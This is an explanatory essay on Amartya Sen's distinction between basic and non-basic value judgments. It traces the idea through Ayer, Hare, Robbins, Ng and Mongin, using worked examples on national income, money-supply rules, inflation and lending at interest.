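# Basic and Non-Basic Value Judgments: Which Moral Views Would Change if the Facts Did

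## Sen's definition and the view it opposed

A value judgment is a judgment that something is good, bad, right or wrong, or that someone ought to do it. A factual belief is a belief about how things are, were or would be, and evidence can support or undermine it. "The city ought to widen the road" is a value judgment, while "a wider road would shorten journeys" is a factual belief. Many people think the city ought to widen the road because they believe this would shorten journeys, and they may change their minds if they learn that wider roads soon fill with new traffic.

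In *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments* (1967), the Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen called a value judgment "basic" for a person if no change in that person's factual beliefs, however far-fetched, would lead them to revise it, and "non-basic" otherwise. The distinction matters wherever people disagree about what to do, because evidence can in principle change only non-basic judgments. It also bears on why someone's moral opinion shifts after a lecture, a news report or a conversation with an AI chatbot, since the person may have learned something about the world or come to value different things.

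### The view that only facts are open to argument

Sen was writing against the idea, common among philosophers and economists in the mid-twentieth century, that values are beyond rational argument. A. J. Ayer stated it bluntly in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*, the book made him the leading English representative of logical positivism. Logical positivists held that a statement has literal meaning only if it is true by definition or if experience can count for or against it.

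Moral statements seemed to pass neither test. On this account, telling a thief "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that the thief stole the money; the word "wrongly" expresses disapproval, as a tone of horror would. A utilitarian could treat moral statements as ordinary factual claims by defining right acts as those that produce happiness, and a subjectivist could do so by defining them as those that some person or group approves of. In *Language, Truth and Logic*, Ayer saw the appeal of both definitions, since either would have made ethics a branch of psychology or sociology, but he rejected both. He held that someone who condemns the theft is expressing a feeling, not reporting one.

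But people do give reasons for their moral judgments. Someone may condemn the theft because the victim was poor. In a remark that Sen quotes, Ayer treated the link between the fact and the reaction as cause and effect: why people respond well to some facts and badly to others is "a question for the sociologist". On this view, the victim's poverty may explain the condemnation, but it cannot support it the way evidence supports a hypothesis.

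The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare left more room for argument. He held that to make a value judgment is to assent to an imperative. A person uses "I ought to do X" as a value judgment only if they accept that assenting to it also means assenting to the command "Let me do X". Hare added that such judgments are universalizable, so anyone who calls murder wrong must call it wrong for everybody. Facts enter when a person applies a principle. In *The Language of Morals*, Hare (1952) compared a decision to an argument with two premises, a principle of conduct and a statement of what the person would in fact be doing under each alternative. For example, someone might decide not to make a remark because of the principle "never say what is false" and the factual premise that the remark is false. If the remark turns out to be true, the decision no longer follows. Sen asked whether the principle itself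 might also rest on beliefs about facts.

Economists made a similar division. Milton Friedman, quoted at length in *Elucidating the Role of Value Judgments in Normative Economics* (Lovera Nieto, 2022), argued in 1953 that most disagreements over economic policy come from different predictions about its consequences, and that where basic values differ, "men can ultimately only fight". Lionel Robbins had earlier written much the same about disagreement over ends. On this view, economists can work on the factual part of a policy dispute but must leave the remaining disagreement over values alone. Sen objected that this remaining disagreement usually involves further questions of fact.

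### Basic and non-basic judgments

Sen began without rejecting Hare's framework, setting aside whether all value judgments imply imperatives and considering only those that do. An obvious objection to Hare's link between judging and commanding is that people often judge that they ought to do something but, out of apathy or weakness, assent to no command to do it. The distinction between basic and non-basic judgments does not depend on that link, because it requires only that a person reaches a verdict and holds some beliefs about the facts.

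Sen calls a value judgment basic for a person if "no conceivable revision of factual assumptions can make him revise the ...", and "non-basic" if some revision would. His example is a person who judges that a rise in national income at base-year prices (with inflation removed) indicates a better economic situation. The judgment is non-basic if the person would no longer hold it if "the poor were poorer and the rich a lot richer". A person's judgment against killing is basic if there is no factual situation in which they would regard killing a human being as justifiable.

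In the income example, suppose a country's national income is 100, of which the rich receive 90 and the poor 10, and a year later it is 120. A woman who knows only the totals calls the rise an improvement, perhaps assuming that everyone's income grew by a fifth, to 108 for the rich and 12 for the poor. She then learns that the rich now receive 112 and the poor 8. If she withdraws her judgment even though the total is still 120, she has shown it to be non-basic. She may care about prosperity as much as before, but her judgment rested on a belief about who had gained, which she may never have put into words until it turned out to be false.

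Welfare economists disagreed about how to judge cases like this example. Bagchi (1999) recounts in *Recognition of complexity leads to humane solutions* that one group refused to compare one person's gain with another's loss. That left them with the Pareto principle, under which a change is an improvement if at least one person gains and nobody loses. The poor in the example lose 2, so the principle can't rank the two outcomes. Other economists proposed compensation tests, which a change passes, roughly, if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The change in the example passes because the rich gain 22. But a person's judgment may also depend on whether the rich actually hand over the 2. That person might well call the outcome better if they do, leaving the rich with 110 and the poor with 10, but not if they merely could.

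Sen's definition gave him a reply to Ayer, who had written as if no value judgment could be disputed on factual grounds. That is true only of judgments that are basic for the person who makes them, and Sen thought it easy to show that not all judgments are. Someone whose value judgments were all basic could settle every moral question he could settle at all "without knowing any of the facts", and such people are, Sen wrote, "to say the least, rare".

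This is a good reply to the claim that reasons never bear on value judgments, but a weaker one to positivism as a whole. A positivist could grant that people argue sensibly about the beliefs underneath their judgments, and still insist that once they agree on every fact, nothing remains to argue about. How much this concession weakens the positivist's position depends on how many judgments are basic and on whether anyone can tell which ones are. Sen also claims that nobody can prove a judgment to be basic, which makes the concession a good deal more damaging.

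Sen returned to the distinction in the fifth chapter of his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, whose expanded edition (Sen, 2017) keeps the original text and adds eleven chapters. The book mainly adds to the 1967 paper by placing the distinction within social choice, the theory of how a group can get from its members' different rankings of policies to one collective ranking. On Bagchi's account, Sen treated most value judgments as combining a ranking of situations with beliefs about how the world works, and warned that many supposedly basic values have an "unsuspected grounding" in false or doubtful beliefs. A social choice theorist who takes people's values as given, and asks only how to combine them, may therefore be including their factual mistakes.

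### Changed verdicts and changed values

A little notation makes the definition easier to apply. Fix one person and one question, such as whether this year's economic situation is better than last year's. Let f stand for a set of factual beliefs that the person might hold, and let V(f) be the verdict that the person gives when believing f. Then:

- the judgment is non-basic if V(f) differs from V(f′) for at least one conceivable pair of belief sets f and f′;
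- the judgment is basic if V(f) is the same for every conceivable f, so that V is constant.

V is the complete list of a person's conditional judgments, each stating what the person would judge if certain facts held, such as "if the poor had lost, I would not call it better". When someone corrects the woman's beliefs about incomes, f is replaced by f′ and her verdict changes from V(f) to V(f′). Although her verdict has reversed, her values have changed if and only if the list itself has changed.

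| | If both groups gain (108 and 12) | If the poor lose (112 and 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | better | not better |
| After it, with values unchanged | better | not better |
| After it, with values changed | better | better |

The bottom row describes an odd but possible case, in which the woman learns that the poor have lost and, in the same conversation, comes to care only about the total. She said "better" before, on a mistaken belief, and she says "better" now, so an observer who recorded only her verdicts would conclude that nothing had changed. An observer can just as easily make the opposite error. Someone who sees a verdict reverse may suppose that the person's values have changed when only their beliefs about the facts have. To tell these cases apart, the observer has to know the person's conditional judgments, and preferably to have asked for them before the correction.

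Some real changes of mind are hard to classify. Bagchi illustrates Sen's argument with a white American who believes that privileging the white man is a basic value of civilisation, and who might change his judgment after having to live for a long time as a black man. Perhaps he learns new facts about how people treat him and what the treatment does to him. In that case V may be unchanged, and his old judgment was non-basic all along. Or perhaps months of humiliation change his conditional judgments in some other way, including those about facts he already knew. Only the first explanation would show that his judgment was non-basic in Sen's sense, and we cannot tell from the experience alone which is correct.

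People can mean two different things when they talk of "losing" values. Nussbaum and Sen (1987), in *Internal Criticism and Indian Rationalist Traditions*, consider what modern technology may do to a society that prizes free, unroutined work. Such work may become hard to find while people still prize it, or people may stop prizing it. Nussbaum and Sen call the first "object failure" and the second "value rejection". They add that a reasoned rejection based on new facts "must command respect". In terms of V, such a rejection may involve no change of values. If people prized unroutined work because they believed it made for a happier life, and then discover that it does not, they can stop prizing it by applying the same conditional judgments to a corrected belief.

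Sen gave three warnings about applying the definition, which Lovera Nieto restates with new examples. A change of wording is not a change of judgment. Jean says that Mary should not eat like a vegetarian, learns that she is a vegan, and then says that she should not eat like a vegan. He has corrected his description of her diet but disapproves of it as before. The imagined fact also does not have to be likely. Someone who thinks that people should eat as they please, but would make an exception if certain diets caused malnutrition, holds a non-basic judgment even if he is sure that such cases are uncommon. The definition covers all conceivable revisions, including improbable and plainly false ones.

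Some judgments contain a condition of their own. A person who says "on summer days I should put on sunscreen" does not revise that judgment by leaving the sunscreen off in winter, because the judgment was only about summer. In the notation, summer belongs to the question, and f covers everything else. If the same person would drop the judgment even for summer on learning that sunscreen cost half a month's income, V does vary and the judgment is non-basic. Lovera Nieto mentions the season and the price together, as if neither could make the judgment non-basic, but under Sen's definition the price can.

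Nobody can therefore classify a sentence as basic or non-basic by inspecting it, because the label belongs to a judgment in one person's value system. A second person may also say that higher national income means a better situation, and may stand by it on hearing that the poor have gone from 10 to 8, because the total is what matters to him. The first speaker's change of mind is no evidence about whether the second person's judgment is basic.

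### What "basic" does not mean

How strongly a person holds a value judgment does not determine whether it is basic. A father may insist forcefully that nobody must ever give his daughter peanuts, then drop the rule the same afternoon when a doctor shows him that she has no allergy. His judgment was intense but non-basic. Another man may disapprove only mildly of petty spite, yet keep that view whatever he learns about the world.

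A subtler mistake is to equate basic judgments with judgments about ends, and non-basic ones with judgments about means. Lovera Nieto comes close to this in relating basic judgments to intrinsic value, the value a thing has for its own sake, and non-basic ones to instrumental value. Judgments about means are normally non-basic, because to value something as a means is normally to believe that it works, and that belief could turn out to be false. But judgments about ends can be non-basic too. A woman may value a friendship only for its own sake, and stop valuing it when she learns that her friend has been feigning affection for years. Her judgment was about an end, but it depended on her belief that the affection was real.

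Sen took most care to distinguish "basic" from "compulsive", his word for a judgment that commits its holder to a choice whatever other reasons there are. Read strictly, Hare's account makes every value judgment compulsive, because saying that something should be done means saying "let us do it", whatever the reasons against it. Sen thought a great many judgments are weaker. Calling one thing "nicer" than another gives a reason for choosing it, but someone may still reject it because it costs too much or has gone out of fashion. Sen therefore saw no contradiction in saying "I prefer X to Y, but what shall I do?" A non-compulsive judgment in favour of X leads to choosing X only if the person accepts no value judgment that gives a reason for choosing Y.

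A judgment is compulsive if accepting it commits a person to a choice, and basic if the person would hold it under any factual beliefs. An official who says "close the bridge today, whatever the reasons for keeping it open" makes a compulsive judgment, but it is non-basic if she would take it back on learning that the cracks were only in the paint. A dentist may hold that causing pain always counts against an action, whatever else he believes. That judgment is basic for him but not compulsive, since he treats pain as one reason among several and still drills.

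Whether a principle is basic constrains whether it can be compulsive. Lovera Nieto reports Sen's argument with the example of a person who believes in both honesty and faithfulness. Suppose both principles are basic and compulsive for her, and consider a conceivable situation in which only a lie would keep faith with a friend. If she believes she is in that situation, she still holds both principles, because they are basic. Since they are also compulsive, faithfulness commits her to lying and honesty commits her to not lying, which is impossible. So at least one of the principles must be non-basic or non-compulsive. She may treat honesty as a strong reason that faithfulness can sometimes outweigh, which makes it non-compulsive. Or she may keep it compulsive because she is convinced that a lie never serves a friend, in which case it rests on a factual belief and is non-basic.

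## Tracing a rule about the money supply back to the facts it rests on

Sen's second example begins with the rule that the government should not let the money supply (the cash and bank deposits that people can spend) grow by a larger percentage than national output. This rule depends on a theory of what causes inflation, whereas the national income judgment depended on a simple fact about who had gained. Someone who comes to doubt the theory may fall back on a more general value judgment, which may depend on further facts. Sen called this "moving backwards" in a passage that the philosopher Hilary Putnam (2002) quotes in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*.

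### From the rule to the judgment against inflation

Economists often start from the equation M × V = P × Y, where M is the money supply, V the average number of times a unit of money changes hands in a year, P the price level and Y national output. For small changes, the growth rates of M and V add up to roughly the same total as those of P and Y. Suppose V is steady and output grows by 3%. If the money supply also grows by 3%, prices stay the same, but if it grows by 8%, prices rise by about 5%. Someone who wants to avoid inflation therefore has a reason to support the rule.

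The equation is true by definition, so a critic will attack the assumption that V is steady. If people leave the extra money in the bank, V might fall by 5% and prices would not rise at all. The evidence partly supports the critic. The Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, reported in *Does money growth help explain the recent inflation surge?* (2023) that money growth and inflation move one-for-one when inflation is high, but that the link is "virtually non-existent when it is low". Countries with stronger money growth did see markedly higher inflation after the pandemic. But Borio, Hofmann and Zakrajšek report in *Money growth and the post-pandemic inflation surge* that this pattern later lost statistical significance once they left out countries with very high inflation. A person who supports the rule only to prevent inflation therefore has a stronger case for it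 where prices are already rising fast than where they have been stable for years.

Suppose the woman lives in a country with stable prices, and the critic persuades her that the theory does not hold there. Sen regarded such an objection as "a legitimate reason against the value judgment in question", but it refutes only her factual premise, that letting the money supply grow faster than output causes inflation. She can still hold her other premise, that the government should not cause inflation, as strongly as before. The critic also has not shown that the government ought to let the money supply grow faster. She has lost her reason for forbidding it, but she may find another.

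She may now state the value behind the rule: "The government should not do anything that leads to inflation." Putnam notes that the logical positivist Hans Reichenbach distinguished basic imperatives from "entailed" ones and allowed rational argument about what the basic ones entail. The rule about the money supply would count as an entailed imperative. The harder question for the positivist is whether facts can also undermine the judgment against inflation.

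### What the judgment against inflation rests on

People's objection to inflation probably depends on factual beliefs, given the reasons they offer for it. In *Why do we dislike inflation?* (2024), Stefanie Stantcheva found that many Americans dislike inflation because they believe it steadily reduces what they can buy, as wages rise much more slowly than prices. According to Axios' *Getting over high inflation is going to take some time* (2024), 80% of the respondents said that prices systematically rise faster than wages, although average wage growth had outpaced inflation the year before. Some economists hold that wages eventually catch up with prices.

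The respondents could still be right after a year in which wages outpaced prices, because wages can lag over several years and average pay can rise even if some people's pay doesn't. Their belief is also hard to correct, because Stantcheva found that people rarely attribute a raise to inflation and instead credit their performance or career progress. Suppose a nurse's pay rises by 5% while prices rise by 3%. She can afford more than last year, but if she thinks her work earned her the whole 5%, she will feel that she lost most of it to inflation. Her judgment depends on a belief about what her raise would have been if prices had been stable. To change her mind, an economist would have to show that it would have been only about 2%, which she can't learn from her payslip.

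If the economist convinced her, she might stop objecting to inflation as such and fall back on another value judgment. The first row of the table is Sen's, and the other rows show one way a real person might continue from it.

| Value judgment | Factual belief beneath it | Judgment to fall back on if the belief is false |
|---|---|---|
| Do not let money outgrow output | Doing so causes inflation | Do nothing that leads to inflation |
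| Do nothing that leads to inflation | Wages lag behind prices | Do nothing that leaves working people poorer |
| Do nothing that leaves working people poorer | Being poorer makes their lives worse | Do nothing that makes people's lives worse |

The judgment against inflation may also depend on a belief about jobs. Milton Friedman argued in 1968 that faster money growth affects employment and output only for a while, and that inflation is the only lasting result. A man who accepts this can oppose all inflation without feeling that he is sacrificing anyone's job. If he learned that slightly higher inflation would permanently halve unemployment, he might decide that the extra inflation was worth accepting. His opposition depends on believing both that inflation does harm and that it has no lasting benefit, so refuting either belief would give him reason to reconsider.

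Sen wrote only that one "might hope" to reach some basic judgments by continuing in this way. Each further judgment could turn out to depend on another factual belief, and philosophers disagree about whether such a chain must end. A person may also stop answering before reaching the end. "Do nothing that makes people's lives worse" sounds final, perhaps only because nobody in the conversation has thought of a fact that would cast doubt on it. Putnam observes that the American philosopher John Dewey denied throughout his career that a rational value system must contain basic judgments, but that Sen never quite did.

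### When several beliefs each suffice

In the examples so far, refuting a single belief has been enough to make someone reconsider. An overdetermined judgment rests on several beliefs, any one of which can sustain it alone. A retired shopkeeper, for example, might support the money rule because he thinks that when money outgrows output, shop prices rise, house prices rise beyond what young families can afford, and politicians spend the new money on winning elections. Any one of these beliefs would be enough for him to keep the rule, but he would drop it if all three were false, so his judgment is non-basic.

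An interviewer who does not know this asks whether he would still support the rule if shop prices did not rise. He says he would, because of house prices and elections. She then asks him to return to his usual view of shop prices and suppose instead that house prices would not rise. She does the same with his belief about politicians. Each time, he says he would still support the rule.

| Shop prices rise | House prices rise | Politicians misuse the money | His verdict on the rule | Did she ask? |
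|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | keep | his present view |
| false | true | true | keep | yes |
| true | false | true | keep | yes |
| true | true | false | keep | yes |
| false | false | true | keep | no |
| false | true | false | keep | no |
| true | false | false | keep | no |
| false | false | false | drop | no |

The shopkeeper's three beliefs can be true or false in eight combinations, so there are seven alternatives to what he now believes. The interviewer has asked about the three in which one belief is false, and he would keep the rule in each. He would also keep it in the three where two beliefs are false. He would give it up only if all three were false, and she has not asked about that case. With ten such beliefs, there would be 1,023 alternatives. Questions about single beliefs would cover ten of them, and only the one in which all ten beliefs are false would reveal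 that the judgment was non-basic. The shopkeeper has answered every question truthfully, but the interviewer will conclude that no fact could change his mind.

She could find the right case just by asking whether he would keep the rule if all three beliefs were false, but only if she had a complete list of his reasons, and he may be unable to give her one. Suppose he also believes, but has never said, that rapid money growth makes a country look weak abroad, and that this too would be reason enough for the rule. He will then keep the rule even when she asks him to imagine that the other three beliefs are false, and the rule will again look basic.

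A real argument can succeed where the interview failed, because real refutations accumulate. If someone convinces the shopkeeper on Monday that shop prices will not rise, he still believes it on Tuesday when they discuss houses, and once he has also changed his mind about the politicians, he has no reason left for his rule. Until then, his critics may think he is inventing excuses for a conclusion he will never abandon. They could avoid this mistake by asking for his reasons before the argument starts, since he can hardly have invented those in reply to objections.

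### Can experts advise on facts alone?

Sen's example suggests that a politician's instruction to "keep inflation down" may rest on a mistake about wages that an economist could correct. This makes it harder for economists who advise governments to say, as they often do, that they supply the facts and leave the values to others. As Hands (2013) recounts in *Mark Blaug on the normativity of welfare economics*, Blaug, a historian of economics, thought that people's values almost always depend on a series of factual beliefs, and so are more open to rational criticism than economists had supposed.

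The welfare economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in *Value Judgments and Economists' Role in Policy Recommendation* (1972) that economists often mistake "subjective judgments of fact" for value judgments. These are estimates of how things are, or would be, that the available evidence cannot settle. Two advisers may both want low inflation, study the same figures and still disagree about whether this year's money growth will push prices up. Because neither can prove the other wrong, an onlooker may think they have different values, when they have made different forecasts. Ng also classed comparisons between one person's gain in happiness and another's loss as subjective judgments of fact, though Lionel Robbins had placed such comparisons outside economic science.

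In Ng's view, economists have no special authority over basic values, but they are better qualified than most people to make subjective judgments of fact close to their own subject. They may therefore offer more than proven results, and an adviser who refuses to give a best guess, calling it a value judgment, is withholding expertise. But when evidence is thin, economists' wishes can influence their judgments. An economist who detests inflation may find the alarming forecast more plausible, and neither the economist nor the client may notice.

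Others defended neutrality by making advice conditional. In a dispute with Blaug that Hands describes, the Dutch economist Pieter Hennipman held that economists can take efficiency as a given goal and recommend ways of reaching it without endorsing it. He warned against calling efficiency desirable in general, since "One may very well prefer an inefficient to an efficient Gestapo." In Sen's terms, approval of efficiency is non-basic for anyone who would withdraw it on learning what the efficient organisation does. An adviser can likewise say, "if you want to avoid inflation, hold money growth down", without saying whether anyone should want to avoid inflation.

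The French economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin argued in *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics* (2006) that economists seldom stay so neutral. His main target was the view that economists need only a few value judgments, which they can easily identify and keep apart from their factual claims. One of his examples was Friedman's proposal, closely related to Sen's rule, that the money supply should grow by a fixed k% a year. Some supporters took it as an order to set something that the central bank controls. Others took it as an order to take suitable steps towards a target, so a bank that took those steps and missed the target had still done its duty. Others saw it only as a means of obeying a different order, "Avoid unnecessary inflation", and some may simply have meant that steady money growth would be good. According to Mongin, they lacked the concepts to describe their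 disagreement. Evidence that money growth does not cause inflation would destroy the case for the rule as a mere means, but someone who thought steady money growth good in itself could still support the rule.

The monetarists, as Friedman and his allies were called, did more than work out how to reach a goal set by politicians. They spent most of their effort defending the rule itself, which meant weighing the lasting damage of inflation against a temporary gain in jobs. Mongin calls this "an evaluative argument throughout" and thinks economists were right to have it. Conditional advice, which compares ways of reaching one goal, would not have been enough, because a government also has to decide whether low inflation with high unemployment is better than somewhat higher inflation with more people in work.

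Mongin's other objection concerns thick terms, words that describe and evaluate at once. One development economist says that people with enough food, basic schooling and health care do not live in poverty. Another replies that they do, if they can afford nothing more. Both may know exactly what these people eat and earn and still disagree about whether such a life is bad enough to count as poverty. Mongin argues that they will not settle the matter until they discuss that evaluation openly. An adviser who reports that a policy "ended poverty" therefore makes both a factual claim and a value judgment.

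Mongin accepted that some of economics is not evaluative, and gave tons of cement and numbers of supermarkets as examples. But thick terms complicate Sen's method of tracing a judgment back, which requires separating the factual belief from the value at every step. A monetarist might want to avoid "unnecessary" inflation, for example. Experts can estimate how many jobs a given rise in prices would save, and for how long. But whether the inflation is unnecessary depends partly on how much those jobs matter, so a correction on this point would not be purely factual.

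## Lending at interest and why no judgment can be shown to be basic

Lionel Robbins, professor of economics at the London School of Economics, held in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that science can often help people who disagree about means. But if they disagree about ends, he wrote, it is "a case of thy blood or mine". His example was lending at interest. If two people understand what they are talking about and disagree about whether charging interest is moral, he thought, "there is no room for argument". According to Scarantino's *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, reviewers in the 1930s mostly disliked the book, but economists soon began to move in the direction it recommended.

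In a passage that Putnam quotes, Sen asked why both parties' judgments about interest must be basic. If the person who condemns interest would change their mind on learning some fact, the two have something to argue about, even if no fact would change the other person's mind. Robbins therefore had to assume that both judgments were basic, which Sen did not find "particularly realistic". Sen also objected more generally that it is "not quite clearly determinable" whether a judgment about an end is basic. If so, Robbins could not have known that either judgment was basic.

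### Facts that might move either side

Suppose a priest condemns all interest and a banker thinks it fair. The priest is thinking of a farmer who borrows 100 after a failed harvest, owes 150 a year later and loses his field. The banker is thinking of a seamstress who borrows 100 to buy a sewing machine, earns an extra 150 with it, repays 110 and keeps the machine and the remaining 40. Each may be generalising from one kind of borrower. The priest might relent if he discovered that nearly all borrowers were like the seamstress, and the banker might support a ban if he discovered that most were like the farmer.

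The priest may answer that it makes no difference who borrows, because a lender should never get back more than he lent. But suppose prices rise by 5% a year. Someone who lends 100 then needs 105 back after a year to buy the same goods. If the priest had always assumed that money keeps its value, he might now accept interest of 5%. Or he might say that he objects to interest because scripture forbids it. That objection also involves a factual belief about what an ancient text means, and he might reconsider if scholars convinced him that the word he reads as "interest" referred only to ruinous rates.

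### Sen's two tests

The priest says that no fact could change his mind about lending at interest. Sen thought such an answer could not settle whether a judgment is basic, because nobody has considered every conceivable circumstance and decided what to say about each. The priest may be sincere but never have thought about inflation, so he is guessing about how he would judge the cases he hasn't considered.

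Sen's other test is to ask the priest about hypothetical facts, including ones that everybody knows to be false. Psychologists and pollsters have asked people such questions about the death penalty, old forests and genetically modified food. This test is better than simply asking the priest whether his judgment is basic, because he has to consider cases he would not have thought of himself. But if he never changes his judgment, Sen wrote, the interviewer has shown only that it is not non-basic "in any obviously relevant way". That result is still useful, because if facts about borrowers, inflation and scripture don't move the priest, the banker's most promising arguments will probably fail.

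The priest may also refuse to suppose that no borrower ever comes to harm, and reply that some always do. He is then judging the world as he believes it to be. The interviewer still doesn't know whether he would judge lending differently if no borrower were harmed, so she would be wrong to write down "unmoved".

### Why proof works in only one direction

Sen concluded that some value judgments are demonstrably non-basic, but that "no value judgment is demonstrably basic". In the notation from the first section, let f₀ stand for the priest's present beliefs. An interviewer can prove his judgment non-basic by finding one conceivable set of beliefs f for which V(f) differs from V(f₀). To prove it basic, she would have to establish that V(f) equals V(f₀) for every conceivable f, and however many she has checked, V(f) might differ for the next one.

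Scientists face the same difficulty with general laws. In *The Scope and Structure of Welfare Economics*, a draft textbook chapter, Dutta and Pattanaik (2003) compare arguments about values with Karl Popper's account of how scientists test theories. A scientist tests the claim that everything of a certain kind has some property by examining one instance after another. A single counterexample refutes the claim, but no number of confirming instances proves it. Similarly, a critic of a moral principle works out what it implies in a particular case and asks whether the person who holds it can accept the result.

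Their example is the principle that a society is better off whenever its income is more equally distributed. Suppose a reform reduces a rich man's income from 100 to 12 and raises a poor man's from 10 to 11. Their incomes are now more equal, but the poor man has gained 1 while the rich man has lost 88. Someone who holds the principle but cannot call this an improvement has to abandon it or add an exception. If they do consider it an improvement, the principle has survived one test, and the critic may look for a harder case. Dutta and Pattanaik point out that the parallel with science is incomplete, because a scientific prediction is tested against facts, whereas here the person who holds the principle decides whether its implication is acceptable.

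Sen's conclusion does not quite follow from logic alone, because people can prove some claims about infinitely many cases. Mathematicians know from the definition of "even" that the square of every even number is even, without checking each one. Some value judgments also follow from definitions. If a woman uses "murder" to mean wrongful killing, no fact could consistently lead her to say that a murder was not wrong. But this holds only because her judgment does not specify which killings are wrong. If she condemns a particular kind of act, the wording of her judgment does not guarantee that she would keep it whatever she learned, so an interviewer has to find out from her answers, case by case.

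### What twenty unmoved answers are worth

Suppose that 5% of possible revisions to the priest's beliefs would overturn his judgment, and that the interviewer picks 20 revisions at random. Each has a 95% chance of leaving his judgment unchanged, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If only 1% of revisions would overturn his judgment, the chance rises to about 82%.

| Share of revisions that would overturn the judgment | Chance that 20 random trials miss them all | Trials needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
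|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

Each time a person keeps a judgment after supposing that the facts are different, the answer is some evidence that the judgment is basic. Suppose the interviewer began by thinking it equally likely that the judgment was basic and that 5% of factual revisions would overturn it. If the person kept the judgment through 20 revisions, she should favour "basic" by nearly three to one. If the alternative was that 1% would overturn it, she should favour "basic" by only about six to five. More trials would strengthen her case but never prove it, because a judgment that only one revision in a billion would overturn is still non-basic.

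Even these figures make the test look better than it is, because they assume a definite set of revisions to draw from. Suppose the interviewer has a list of 100 revisions, five of which would overturn the judgment. A colleague then divides each of the other 95 into ten versions, according to the borrower's age. The list now has 955 entries, still only five of which would overturn the judgment, so the chance that 20 random trials miss all five rises from 36% to 90%, although nothing about the priest has changed. Neither list is the correct one, so "5% of conceivable revisions" has no fixed meaning.

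A good interviewer would begin with the facts most likely to matter rather than choose at random, and she might find the decisive one on the third attempt. But she can only ask about facts she can think of, and she cannot calculate the chance that she has overlooked one.

### Killing and utilitarianism

Bagchi summarises Sen as saying that few value judgments are as basic as "thou shalt not kill". Sen himself was more cautious. He used the rule against killing as an example but left open whether it is basic for anyone.

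Suppose a woman says that killing is never justified. The interviewer describes a driver trapped in a burning lorry. Nobody can free him, and he begs a policeman to shoot him. If the woman thinks the policeman should shoot, her judgment is non-basic. If she doesn't, the interviewer can describe a gunman about to fire on a class of children. If she condemns killing him too, perhaps no fact would change her judgment, or perhaps she believes that nobody can ever be certain enough that a killing will save lives. When the interviewer asks her to suppose that the policeman is certain, she may reply, like the priest, that he never could be.

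Utilitarianism, the view that people ought to do whatever produces the greatest total happiness, looks like a better candidate for a basic judgment. New facts change what it recommends but don't seem to change the principle. A utilitarian who learns that a medicine is harmful stops recommending it, but he still aims for the greatest total happiness. Yet Sen argued, as Putnam reports, that the better-known versions of utilitarianism are best understood as non-basic in their compulsive forms, which let nothing outweigh happiness.

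One possible route to that conclusion follows the earlier argument about honesty and faithfulness, and Robbins supplied a suitable test case. People often argue that moving money from rich to poor increases total happiness, because an extra pound adds more to a poor person's happiness. According to Scarantino, Robbins replied that a rich person could in principle get far more satisfaction from money than a poor one. Suppose this is true, and moving £100 from a poor woman to a rich man would lower her happiness by 5 units and raise his by 8. Utilitarianism in its compulsive form then requires the transfer.

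A utilitarian who refuses to make the transfer cannot say that fairness outweighs happiness here, because his principle would then be only one reason among several, and no longer compulsive. He has to give the principle up. It turns out that he had accepted it partly because he believed it would never require taking from the poor to please the rich, so it was non-basic for him. But another utilitarian might reluctantly accept the transfer, and the case would then be no evidence against the claim that the principle is basic for her.

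Yew-Kwang Ng took a view much like hers. In *Welfarism*, Ng (1981) argued against Sen that social welfare depends only on the welfare of individuals, and treated the ban on torture and the protection of liberty as non-basic. Someone who agrees with Ng values liberty because free people live better lives. If liberty made everyone miserable, they would give up liberty and keep their principle about welfare, while Sen might do the reverse. The case itself can't show which of the two principles is basic, because that depends on which one a particular person would abandon.

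People can also protect a principle by narrowing it. Ng (1990) confined welfarism to the assessment of consequences, holding that consequences are good or bad only because of their effects on individuals' utility. Someone who condemns a lie that harms nobody is then no longer a counterexample, because she may not be objecting to its consequences. But the narrower principle is a new judgment, and avoiding one counterexample does not show that it will avoid others.

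### How strange may the facts be?

Sen's definition covers every conceivable revision of a person's beliefs, and that may be too many. The woman who condemns all killing would presumably reconsider if she came to believe that human beings were machines without feelings or desires. If that change of belief counts, her judgment is non-basic, and perhaps nearly all judgments are. The label would then not distinguish her from a priest who would change his mind after reading next year's figures on lending.

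Sen could accept this result, since Robbins's position is even weaker if almost no judgments are basic. But it makes the fact that a judgment is non-basic much less interesting. In an actual dispute, it matters more how far-fetched the decisive fact would have to be. Dutta and Pattanaik make a similar point about counterexamples to principles. An egalitarian can add an exception for reforms that take 88 from the rich to give 1 to the poor, which concedes very little if such reforms hardly ever happen but a lot if they are common. Economists can investigate how common they are, so facts also help determine how much a counterexample matters.

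Some strange suppositions give a person a reason to change a judgment without testing that judgment. Suppose a tyrant will destroy a city unless the priest comes to approve of lending at interest. The priest now has an excellent reason to want a different opinion, and might even ask a hypnotist to give him one. But by his existing values, charging interest is still wrong even in this situation, so his verdict has not changed.

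Strange cases raise a more serious difficulty. Suppose the woman pictures the burning lorry and says that the policeman should shoot. Her answer shows that her original judgment was non-basic only if she held this conditional judgment all along. But picturing the scene may have changed her values, or she may have had no view about such cases until then.

The interviewer can look for signs that the woman's values have changed by asking her about other killings before and after the lorry case. If she now approves of some that she condemned earlier, and has learned nothing new about them, her values have probably shifted. If those answers stay the same, she has more likely applied values she already had. But the interviewer cannot check her answer about the lorry this way. The interviewer would have had to describe that case to learn what she first thought of it, and the description may be what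 changed her mind.

This weakens the half of Sen's asymmetry that looked secure. One genuine counterexample does prove a judgment non-basic, but the interviewer needs evidence that it is genuine. If someone stops calling a rise in national income an improvement after hearing that the poor have become poorer, she has little reason to doubt the counterexample. But people abandon their firmest judgments only in outlandish cases, where they are most likely to be making up their minds as they speak. She may therefore be unable to prove whether those judgments are basic.

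### What remains of Robbins's claim

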